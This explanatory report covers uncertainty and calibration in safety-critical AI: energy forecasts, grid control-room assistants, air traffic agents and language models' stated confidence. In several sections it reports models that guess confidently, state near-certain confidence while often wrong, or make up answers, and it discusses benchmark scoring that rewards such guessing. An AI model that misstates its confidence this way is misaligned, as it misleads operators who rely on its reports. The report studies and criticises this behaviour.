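The correction moved the ends of every hour's range by the same amounts, so it could not widen the range just before a price spike. Recalibration failed to turn agent B into agent C for much the same reason. A different model, which keeps past spikes in its data, covered 37 of the 52 hours. Agrawal and O'Sullivan then combined this model with the neural network and a standard benchmark. The combination covered 34 of the 52 hours. Its overall coverage was 90.0 per cent, and its ranges were slightly narrower than the conformal ones.

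The test is a little harsh because it selects hours by their actual prices. Even a perfect forecaster's 90 per cent range would miss more than a tenth of the hours with the most extreme prices. A fairer test would require 90 per cent coverage under every set of conditions known in advance, but *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. Engineers can instead calibrate separately for a few broad groups, if each has enough past cases.

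### Hurricanes and hot days

When the data shift between calibration and use, they are no longer exchangeable, and even average coverage can miss its target. Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026), in *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, predicted how severe weather-related power cuts would be in US counties. They used errors from 2023 to set the width of ranges meant to cover 90 per cent of power cuts, then tested the ranges on 2024. The ranges covered 86.1 per cent of power cuts overall but only 47.6 per cent of those from tropical cyclones. Golkar and colleagues attribute the shortfall to hurricanes that struck the mainland in 2024, after a much quieter 2023.

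Calibrating separately for each type of storm corrected most of the shortfall and widened the ranges by only 11 per cent. However, the storm types came from reports written afterwards. A utility deciding where to send repair crews would need to forecast the type, and a wrong forecast could give it the wrong range.

In a transport test, *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) used errors from vehicles driving straight to set ranges meant to cover 90 per cent of turning vehicles. The ranges covered 66.9 per cent. A correction designed for this kind of change in conditions raised coverage to 90.5 per cent.

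Corrections of this kind can't do much when the new conditions lie entirely outside the data. Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, with a target coverage of 95 per cent. In familiar conditions, every conformal method reached at least 94.6 per cent coverage on every dataset. Under the hardest shifts, the 11 methods that always gave an answer had average coverage of between 40 and 75 per cent.

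The twelfth, a conformal method that gives more weight to past cases resembling the new one, could decline to answer. In one test, the models learned a power plant's output from the coolest three quarters of hours and had to predict it for the hottest quarter. This method declined 95 per cent of the time, and its ranges contained the true output in 93 per cent of the remaining cases. An operator would have to take over on almost every hot day.

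Gaussian processes, the type of model behind the hydrogen ranges, averaged 70 per cent coverage under the hardest shifts. Their ranges widened away from the training data, but how much depended on the formula used to measure similarity. On data from a ship's gas turbine, one formula covered every case, but its ranges were useless because they were twice as wide as the full spread of values in the dataset. Another covered 80 per cent. Lawal and colleagues found that tests on familiar data did not show which formula would work better on unfamiliar data. The hydrogen ranges may well widen in an unfamiliar ship's tank room, but the channel experiments do not show whether they would widen enough.

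### A shutdown that ignores the forecast

Flehmig and colleagues advise operators to trigger a protective measure when uncertainty is high, rather than hold back. An operator could, for example, slow the hydrogen transfer or turn on the ventilation. But the 95 per cent range is on average three times as wide as the flammable limit of 4 per cent, so an operator who acts whenever the top of the range passes that limit may act on nearly every leak. That could be the right policy for hydrogen, but the forecast would then add little to a plain leak alarm. No operators took part in the study.

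The emergency shutdown system contains no AI. When the sensors detect hydrogen above the flammable limit, conventional logic closes the valves and stops the pumps, regardless of the forecast. Operators can also trigger a shutdown by hand. The predictor only gives advice and can't start or block a shutdown. Flehmig and colleagues therefore place it at usage level D in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety. This level is for AI that is not part of a safety function and cannot interfere with one.

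Imagined figures show how the two systems might work together. If the predictor misses one dangerous build-up in ten, the shutdown system fails in one in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail in one in 10,000. But their failures may not be entirely independent, because the predictor uses copies of the shutdown system's sensor readings. A sensor that reads too low could make both fail.

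The shutdown also makes the predictor's confidence easier to check. Without it, a missed build-up could cause an explosion, so the operator would need at least 99.9 per cent confidence before doing nothing. The shutdown usually reduces the result of a miss to an expensive interruption. If that interruption costs 20 times as much as a needless protective measure, 95 per cent confidence is enough, leaving aside the small chance that the shutdown fails too. Testing a claim of 95 per cent confidence takes 59 cases without a failure, compared with 2,995 for 99.9 per cent.

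This arrangement depends on having a safe way to stop. Closing the valves ends the transfer and leaves the ship at the quay. Stopping is riskier for power grids and robotaxis, because disconnecting one line can overload others and a stopped car can block an ambulance.

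## AI assistants in grid control rooms and air traffic control trials

The hydrogen predictor shows an uncertainty range with every forecast. The AI assistants now reaching grid control rooms mostly give operators other reasons to trust their advice. Some run the advice through a simulator first, and others show the data or documents behind an answer. The table compares five of these assistants.

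| Tool | What the operator sees | What the software checks by calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridOptions | Several plans, with pros and cons | Power flows under each plan | None |
| GridMind (prototype) | A written answer with a solver's figures | Power balance, voltages, line loadings | Warnings in words, no probability |
| eGridGPT (design) | Suggestions that passed a simulation | The effect of each suggestion on the grid | None described |
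| AI Genie | Flagged maintenance requests, answers with citations | Effects on the grid model and the market | None described |
| aLLarMa | A diagram, a table and an explanation | None described | None described |

### GridOptions: several plans to choose from

The Dutch and German grid operator TenneT introduced GridOptions, a tool that suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines by changing how the grid is connected. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), the tool has shown that even simple plans of this kind could reduce line congestion by 10 to 20 per cent. Managing congestion cost Germany €2.9 billion in 2024, according to *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026), so the savings could be large. That paper describes another such optimiser, which planners at two European grid operators are testing.

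GridOptions looks as far as 24 hours ahead and searches for plans that differ from one another. Some keep the grid further from its limits, while others are simpler to carry out. Leyli-abadi and colleagues explain that an operator who is given a single recommendation can only accept or reject it, but one who sees the evidence for and against several can apply her own expertise. They expect offering several recommendations to reduce both overreliance and underreliance.

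The operator can't tell from the choice of plans how likely any of them is to work. If the wind forecast is wrong, every plan may fail for the same reason. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest an alert when the tool recommends an action nobody has seen before. This would be a simple self-report about unfamiliar conditions and wouldn't require a probability.

### GridMind: a language model in front of a solver

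Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, built GridMind so that engineers can ask for grid studies in plain English. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes a language model that interprets the request and calls a conventional solver to calculate the power flows. The software then checks that the solver found a solution, that supply and demand balance and that the grid stays within its limits. Finally, the model writes an answer using only numbers from the stored results.

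In one example, a user types "solve 118", asking GridMind to solve a standard test grid with 118 connection points. GridMind replies that the solver succeeded, but also reports 4,242 megawatts of demand and only 3,868 of generation. It calls the 374-megawatt gap a "notable issue" that may be a reporting error, and recommends checking the data.

The cause may be harmless. Jin and colleagues list 54 generators for this grid, but the run counted 53, so the total may have left one out. GridMind did not identify the cause. When the user asked for a study of equipment failures, it used the same base case, repeated the warning and recommended new equipment. The software also gave the solution a quality score of 7.2 out of 10. Jin and colleagues do not report how often solutions with that score are wrong, so an operator cannot use it as a confidence figure.

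Jin and colleagues also asked six language models to find the five most critical lines in the same grid. Five models gave the same list and a worst overload of 137 per cent. The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, listed one different line and reported 165 per cent. There was no reference answer for the ranking, and the models' agreement is weak evidence because they all used the same tools and could share a mistake. The overload figures are easier to check, since a solver can calculate the result of every single-line failure.

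Oddly, the example conversation reports no overloads on this grid after any single failure, and its detailed checks show line loadings below 5 per cent. Different settings might explain the contrast with the 137 per cent figure, but Jin and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. Even when every number comes from a solver, the solver may have solved a different problem from the one the user had in mind.

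Argonne National Laboratory's feature article *GridMind* quotes co-developer Kibaek Kim as saying that "all numerical results and recommendations come from trusted, tested tools". This overstates the tools' role in the recommendations, because the language model itself ranks the critical lines and proposes remedies. The claim of consistently correct results also rests on few trials. On the 118-point grid, all the models succeeded in every run of the main scheduling task, but apparently each had only five runs. Five successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent.

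A separate agent with nearly the same name, which studies requests to connect to the grid, also uses solvers for its calculations and checks its answers against their output. It passed 49 of 56 test cases, according to *Grid-Mind* (2026).

### eGridGPT: only the suggestions that pass

Choi, Jain and colleagues at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (now the National Laboratory of the Rockies) proposed a control-room assistant with a more elaborate simulation step in *eGridGPT* (2024). A language model would draft suggestions from the operator's question and live grid data. A digital twin, which is a simulation kept up to date with the real grid, would test them and discard the poor ones. The operator could then add complications, such as a failed communication link, and have the suggestions tested again. Only suggestions the software rated safe would go to the operator for a final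 decision.

Showing operators only the drafts that pass a simulation should remove many bad suggestions, but it also hides how many drafts failed. If nine out of ten fail, the language model is probably unreliable on that problem, but the operator sees only the one that passed.

Let g be the share of drafts that are sound, and let f be the chance that an unsound draft passes anyway because its fault is something the simulation does not cover. If every sound draft passes, the chance that a suggestion on the screen is sound is

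g / [g + (1 − g)f]

With f at 10 per cent, the results are as follows.

| Sound drafts | Chance that a passed suggestion is sound |
|---|---|
| 70% | 96% |
| 30% | 81% |
| 10% | 53% |

These figures are invented, but they show how a draft that passes the same test can be almost certainly right on a routine day and only slightly more likely right than wrong in an unusual emergency. An easy way for the assistant to report its uncertainty would be to show the operator how many drafts failed, and someone could later check how well that number predicted bad advice.

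In the only test that Choi and colleagues report, a language model matched equipment names between two grid models. It finished within a minute, while staff usually need several weeks. A simulation of one grid event using the matched grid model closely resembled the simulation from the operational model. The test did not involve advice to operators. Choi and colleagues planned to test eGridGPT on the certification exams that grid operators take. An exam score would measure how often the assistant answered correctly, but not whether it recognised the questions it got wrong.

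*Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) shows that the project had an alarm dashboard by June 2026. The remaining hurdles Choi lists include accuracy and extreme cases that were absent from the AI's training data.

### What a solver can and cannot verify

Choi also writes that the grid "follows the physical laws, not probabilistic outcomes". Given the right inputs, a solver can calculate very accurately whether a plan overloads a line. But the inputs are less certain, especially when they include weather forecasts for the next day.

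Suppose a plan leaves a line at 95 per cent of its capacity according to the forecast. The solver reports no overload. If forecast errors for that line follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the chance of an overload is

1 − Φ((100 − 95)/4) = 11%

For a forecast further ahead, with a standard deviation of 8 points, the chance of an overload is 27 per cent. The plan passes the check in both cases. The software could compute this uncertainty by running the solver on many possible forecasts and reporting how often the line overloads. Engineers could then compare those percentages with how often overloads occurred.

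More forecasts would not help if the assistant had misunderstood the request, or if the grid model showed a switch as closed when it was open, because every simulation would contain the same error. An assistant can reduce this risk by repeating the request and its main assumptions before it starts. For example, EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electricity companies, says that its grid-study assistant, Raphson, drafts a scope of work for the engineer to approve before it sets up the simulations (EPRI, 2026).

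A solver also can't show whether the assistant missed a better plan, because it tests only the plans it receives. It can easily simulate all 186 single failures of a line or transformer in the 118-point grid, and even all 17,205 possible pairs. But the 70,000 or so switching actions in the 2021 grid competition make about 4.9 billion sequences of two. Searching a small part of these can find a good plan without showing how much better the best one is.

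Mathematical optimisation can sometimes show the most that a better plan could save. Some methods calculate both the best plan found so far and a lower bound on the cost of any plan. If the plan costs €100,000 and the bound is €95,000, a better plan could save at most €5,000. An operator could act on that figure, although it holds only for the equations in the optimiser, which often simplify the real grid.

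### Field reports from US grid operators

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of California's grid and coordinates reliability across much of the western United States. In that wider role, it receives more than 700 new requests a day to take power plants or lines out of service, usually for maintenance. Reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time. CAISO now uses AI Genie, a set of language-model agents from the software company OATI, to help.

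*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* is a vendor's account of the system, written by Khuhro, an OATI executive, after a 2026 conference panel of grid operators and researchers. Every night the agents check more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes and flag anomalies. Other agents answer, with citations, questions about operating procedures and watch for emerging problems. Staff see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision.

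The results CAISO reported on the panel were about speed and a new view of spare capacity. The 2025 pilot also measured success first by how long reviews took, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. OATI's Abhimanyu Thakur told Latitude Media that Genie could pick out the three most important documents for a review and said, "we're not really doing predictions here". But picking three documents out of hundreds implies that the others don't matter, which can be wrong.

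*Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO's own account of the pilot by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes source references as a widely used defence against hallucination. References let an operator check what the assistant included but don't show what it left out. RTO Insider quotes an industry source who says such assistants usually get the answer right but sometimes do not, even when they work only from a company's own documents.

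An audience member asked the panel how to test for critical events that a model misses. According to Khuhro's summary, the panel's answer was to compare the AI with classical methods, validate each use separately and keep people as a second line of defence. Khuhro adds that "calibration has to be earned, not presumed", but gives no calibration figures. Human review may weaken over time, because automation bias could lead reviewers to look less closely at unflagged requests.

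CAISO could measure this by having reviewers closely examine 600 random requests that Genie had not flagged, which would take only about 34 hours of staff time at the current rate of review. If they found no serious errors, CAISO could be 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, that at most 0.5 per cent of unflagged requests contain one. That limit would still allow up to three or four faulty requests a day. A grid operator has far fewer blackouts than maintenance requests, so testing a blackout warning this way would take much longer.

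EPRI makes a bolder claim about aLLarMa, an assistant that answers questions about grid alarms. In slides from March 2026, it says that guardrails "eliminate hallucinations" because the operational data stay separate from the language model. This design could prevent the model from inventing alarms, but it's less clear how it would keep the software from misinterpreting a question and retrieving real alarms that don't answer it. At the panel, Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned that language models make up types of data and sometimes ignore instructions, such as which query language to use.

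aLLarMa also has an expert mode with shorter explanations and, since 2026, basic suggested actions. EPRI should check that the shorter version keeps any caveats, because an experienced dispatcher is probably the person most likely to act on a suggestion.

Anderson's laboratory is also working on operator training. Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, proposes that operators compare cases a model classified correctly with similar ones it got wrong. They would learn where the model tends to fail without relying on its self-reports. This could help them adjust their trust to differences in the model's reliability from case to case, but they would need to repeat the training after any update that changed the model's mistakes.

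### The missing calibration figures

Three searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026, one each for power systems, nuclear power and air traffic control, found no calibration figures for language models on questions from these fields. The searches were narrow, and companies may have unpublished results. The best evidence comes from general tests. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, found that current models are overconfident on average.

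The closest test for power systems is *PS-HalluBench*, which put 200 questions to ten models in 2026. Some questions ask for a calculation, and others contain a doubtful premise. In one, an unreliable report suggests that part of the grid has been cut off, and the model has to assess that claim before planning the power supply. If the report is wrong and the model accepts it, the calculation could be correct for the grid as reported but not for the real one, and a solver would not catch the mistake.

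*PS-HalluBench* (2026) measures how often the models fail. A calibration test would also need a confidence figure for each answer, which researchers could collect by asking the models the same questions again. Researchers should not treat the 2,000 answers as independent, because different models may fail on the same questions. *PS-HalluBench* accounts for this by grouping the ten answers to each question when calculating its error margins.

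Other tests measure reliability less directly. In *Testing Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Power System Analysis*, Slavchev, Keller and colleagues trained a small model on material from a power engineering textbook and scored it on how closely its answers resembled the reference answers and how well it predicted their wording. It did well on both, but a wrong answer can still closely resemble the right one, as "the line is not overloaded" resembles "the line is overloaded". For calculations, the system runs a script and the model only interprets the output.

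Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, surveyed AI agents in power systems, vehicles, computing and communications. They recommend explicit uncertainty reports and indicators that show operators whether a system's behaviour is normal, degraded, abnormal or unsafe. They also found that all four fields lack both standard tests of trustworthiness and adequate human oversight of agents.

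### Air traffic agents on a trainee's course

Air traffic controllers already have software that predicts where aircraft will go and warns of possible conflicts, but it does not suggest what to do. Project Bluebird is developing agents that decide for themselves, so far only in simulation. Its partners are the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the main British air traffic control company.

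*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) assessed two of these agents, Hawk and Falcon, with a test based on the first course that NATS trainees take. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and Falcon uses an optimisation algorithm to plan a path for each aircraft; neither is a language model.

Each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute exercises in a fictional airspace called Medway. The exercises came from the course's final assessment, and the developers had not seen them. An instructor watched each run, graded the agent in four areas and wrote a report. A certified assessor then considered the reports together. To pass, an agent needed a satisfactory grade in every area. The table shows which grades were satisfactory.

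| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hawk improved considerably after its developers used the instructors' comments to revise its rules, but neither agent passed. Both failed on safety, although the assessor's comments record no case in which aircraft came too close. Aircraft must be at least five nautical miles apart sideways or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Trainees also learn to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller gives no further ones. For example, two aircraft might be due to pass six miles apart, but a stronger wind or a slow pilot could bring them closer than five, so a careful controller would first put them at different heights. The assessor noted six occasions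 when Hawk did not ensure separation in this way, and one unsafe instruction.

A short test provides much more information under this standard than under a count of near misses. Three exercises without a loss of separation are compatible with a loss in up to 63 per cent of such exercises. The instructors examined the safety margin behind each instruction and found seven faults in 90 minutes of traffic.

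The instructors were also judging something close to calibration, because an agent that leaves too little margin is acting as if its predictions were more certain than they are. But the agents did not report confidence, so the test could not show whether their confidence was lowest for the instructions that the instructors criticised.

The assessment only partly covers the ability to recognise one's own limits. One criterion under controlling is that a controller takes responsibility for "detecting and resolving own errors", but the published results give no separate grade for it. An agent could also meet it by correcting a mistake after it becomes visible on the radar, without having expected one. Carvell and colleagues left out the human factors area, which includes a trainee's resilience after mistakes, and say that adapting it for machines will be a critical part of future work.

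A more direct test would take little extra work. The agent could give the probability that an instructor will object to each instruction, and the written reports would show whether one did. Disagreement among instructors would limit how well any agent could score. When at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded runs, the average rank correlation between their scores was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They agreed about as much on the agents' runs as on those of human trainees.

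Carvell and colleagues also want to turn the instructors' judgements into numerical measures that can guide an agent's design. They cite some initial work on this.

*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes another Bluebird agent, Mallard, which addresses the safety failures more directly. Mallard follows rules that people can inspect and searches for a complete safe plan for all the aircraft. Before it commits to a manoeuvre, it simulates variations in wind, differences in how pilots respond and a loss of communication.

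Those simulations could also be used to compute uncertainty. If a manoeuvre stays safe in all of 200 random scenarios, the rule of three puts the risk at no more than 1.5 per cent, provided the scenarios match real conditions. If Mallard finds no safe plan, it has a reason to hand over to a controller, just as the winner of the grid competition sent an alarm when its search failed. Mallard was still in development at the time of the trial, and Carvell and colleagues plan to put it through the same course when it is ready.

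## Language models asked how sure they are of an answer

The assistants now entering grid control rooms rarely report a probability, but an operator can always ask a language model for one. Researchers have mostly tested the replies on single questions with known answers. This is the simplest test of stated confidence because the model has to judge only one answer, not a long series of actions in which a mistake could go unnoticed.

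### Before and after post-training

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. For open questions, they had the model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. The estimates improved when the model first considered several of its own attempts. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the predictions there were poorly calibrated.

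Much of this calibration comes from initial training, in which models learn to predict the next word of a huge body of text. Each prediction is penalized using the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, based on the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* why this tends to produce calibration. If a model gave too much probability to some group of texts, scaling those probabilities down would lower its penalty, so training tends to remove the error.

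Developers then turn the predictor into an assistant through post-training, which rewards responses that people or automatic checks rate highly. Kalai and colleagues reprint two charts of GPT-4's performance on multiple-choice questions from OpenAI's 2023 report. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave to the options closely matched how often they were right, but the match was worse afterwards. A rater's approval is not a proper scoring rule, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

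The GPT-4 charts used the model's internal probabilities, which companies often don't give their customers. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number may be no worse. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites 2023 research finding that post-trained models' stated confidence could be more reliable than their internal probabilities.

The wording of a question can change a model's reply, though. In an example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model correctly named lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal, but replied that it did not know when the same question began with "Do you know the answer?" On another question, it replied that it did not know when asked directly, but made up a detailed answer when asked whether it knew.

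### Humanity's Last Exam

The largest public comparison of accuracy and stated confidence uses Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 experts. The company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, developed it together. Each model gives an answer and a confidence figure. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page gives both accuracy and calibration error for 53 models. Its calibration error resembles the ECE but squares the gaps, which gives large ones more weight:

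calibration error = √( Σ (n(m)/n) · (acc(m) − conf(m))² )

This figure is always at least as large as the model's overconfidence, so adding it to the accuracy gives an upper limit on the model's average confidence, shown in the last column. The model names come from Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* and an earlier copy of it.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Average confidence, at most |
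|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |
| Second highest | 46.5% | 20 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 | 87% |
| Lowest accuracy | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |

Calibration error has fallen mainly because accuracy has risen. The ten weakest models average 4.6 per cent accuracy and a calibration error of 83. The nine most accurate models with a published calibration error average 43 per cent accuracy and a calibration error of 44. Accuracy is 38 points higher and calibration error 39 points lower, as you would expect if models had become more accurate but their stated confidence had stayed at almost 90 per cent.

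Some models don't fit the pattern. Two have almost the same accuracy, about 46.5 per cent, but calibration errors of 20 and 51. Another gets 20 per cent of the questions right but has an error of 34, lower than that of eight of the nine most accurate models. Calibration had begun to improve by April 2025, when Han (2025) reported in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* that o3 and o4-mini had significantly lower errors than their predecessors.

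The exam is also a harsh test of calibration. Its organisers accepted only questions that had stumped several leading models of the time, which favours questions that models tend to answer confidently but wrongly. An investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse also suggested that about 30 per cent of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions were wrong. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong, which makes it look overconfident.

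The strongest models of late 2026 do much better on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions launched in September. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80 per cent on it and GPT-6.2 Astra 72 per cent. High accuracy makes calibration error harder to interpret. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time and always states 100 per cent confidence has a calibration error of 20, the same as the best-calibrated model in the table, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

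### The same models on other questions

A model's calibration can change completely from one set of questions to another. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions in four categories. These were spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, identifying a particular word in a well-known book, and questions that are unanswerable without direct knowledge, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four. The same model's confidence on Humanity's Last Exam would badly mislead an operator who had seen only that result.

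Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score someone would get by guessing at random and always reporting 25 per cent confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, although it is one of Google's most recent models. Within the GPT-5 family, the lowest reasoning setting scored 0.141 and the two higher ones scored 0.117 and 0.121.

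A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got a Brier score of 0.105, nearly the same as the best models. The volunteer answered 70.5 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 82.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but gave better confidence estimates. Someone with accuracy a who always reports a as their confidence gets a Brier score of a(1 − a), which would be 0.208 for the volunteer and 0.143 for Gemini. The volunteer's actual score was about half what this formula gives, while Gemini's was only 28 per cent lower. One person is a weak human baseline, but the comparison shows that a model with high accuracy can get a good Brier score even if it is poor at judging its own answers.

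More recent models differ a lot in how well calibrated they are. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 per cent confidence on average and was right about 82 per cent of the time. It stated 90 to 100 per cent confidence in almost all its answers, so a dispatcher who checked only answers below 87.5 per cent would hardly ever check one. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the standard test and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

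The gap was far larger when nobody knew the answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open geometry conjectures that it had at least a 50 per cent chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. Removing unclear or already solved problems left 87. Proving a conjecture takes many steps, but each attempt ends in a single result, and a proof-checking program verified the successful attempts.

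| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The model predicted that it would solve about 54 problems, but it solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.09 it would have scored by giving every problem a 10 per cent chance of success. Khaitan and colleagues found that it often treated a plausible first step as a nearly complete proof. Choosing the problems it rated itself most likely to solve also made overconfidence likely, because those would include many for which it had overestimated its chances.

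The probabilities still helped to rank the problems. The AUROC was 0.71, at the low end of the range that Yona and colleagues found for factual questions, but because there were only nine successes, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. The 17 problems with a stated chance of at least 75 per cent were about three times as likely to be solved as the rest. A mathematician could sensibly start with those, as long as she did not treat the stated probabilities as the actual chances of success.

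### Why guessing pays

Models often answer even when they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each date looked definite, so a reader could tell that the model was guessing only by comparing the answers.

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that some of language models' errors have a statistical cause. No pattern links people to their birthdays, so a model can learn a birthday only from text that states it. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear just once, a similar share of the birthdays people ask about probably never appeared there. A model fresh from its initial training should then get at least 20 per cent wrong. Post-training could teach it to avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues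 argue that the tests developers compete on discourage that answer.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right then gains 0.2 points on average, while declining to answer gains none. If a wrong answer costs c points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − c(1 − p)

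If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses c points, a guess with probability p of being right has a positive expected score only if c is less than p/(1 − p). For a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right, the limit is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 points. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first says "I don't know" to the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets eight right.

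| Cost of a wrong answer | Model that declines | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 68 |
| 0.25 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 60 | 36 |

The guessing model scores higher under the usual rules, even though it gives 32 wrong answers and the other model gives none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine, including Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give partial credit for it, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contains a false statement. Scale publishes calibration error on its leaderboard and stresses its importance, but ranks models by accuracy.

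Kalai and colleagues propose adding a penalty for wrong answers to the established tests and stating it in the instructions. The model would be told to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, which is 1 point at a threshold of 50 per cent and 9 at 90 per cent. (They give 2 for 75 per cent, but their formula gives 3.) The dispatcher who checks every answer below 87.5 per cent confidence would want a penalty of 7.

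Stating the threshold makes the comparison fairer, because a single model can then adapt and do best at every threshold. When the threshold is hidden, a cautious model may score best under one penalty and a bolder one under another. An evaluator can also repeat the test at several thresholds, which would test a model's confidence through its decisions to answer, without asking it for a number. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a model that follows the instructions and estimates its own reliability accurately should be right in more than 90 per cent of the cases it answers.

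### Objections to the remedy

A penalty for wrong answers favours models with accurate confidence estimates, but does not make a model's estimates more accurate. If GPT-5.6 Sol took the test above with a threshold of 90 per cent, it would answer nearly everything, because it nearly always claims more than 90 per cent confidence. At 82 per cent accuracy, it would lose an average of 0.8 points per question, so it would score higher by answering none of the questions. Such a score might push its developers to fix the problem, but they would still need a training method that works.

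The incentive may also be only part of the cause. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations. One is that post-training rewards what raters like, and raters prefer answers that agree with them. Changing how public tests are scored would not change that reward. The other is a mathematical proof that no language model can be free of hallucinations across all possible questions. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only what it could with a database and a calculator and otherwise said "I don't know". That is true, but such a system would answer very few questions. A useful model has to judge which questions it can answer, and it can get that wrong.

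Very high thresholds are hard to test this way. For the dispatcher who needs 99.9 per cent confidence, the penalty would be 999 points. One mistake would cancel 999 right answers, so the result of a short test would depend mostly on luck. An operator also learns much less from "I don't know" than from a probability. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves out degrees of uncertainty and counts all errors as equally serious.

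Penalizing wrong answers to encourage AI systems to abstain has had little direct testing. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, introduced negative scores for this purpose in October. Five systems had 24 hours to work on ten problems. The best solved nine. The system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, solved none, and every proof it submitted had major errors despite the penalty. The key findings do not compare how often systems declined to answer with and without the penalty. A proper test would give the same model the same questions under both conditions.

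### Forecasting tournaments score the probability itself

Forecasters have no reason to misstate their confidence under a strictly proper scoring rule, and language models do well in this setting. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which bots built on language models compete with professional forecasters. Both answer questions such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or whether a company will file for a stock market listing by a certain date. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie.

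Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithmic score. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots were 20 points behind the professionals, which on a yes-or-no question is like giving 57 per cent to an outcome that the professionals gave 70 per cent. By spring 2026, the gap was 1.25 points. This near-tie doesn't prove that the teams are equally good, since Wilson's p-value of 0.935 implies that the true gap could be about six points either way. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

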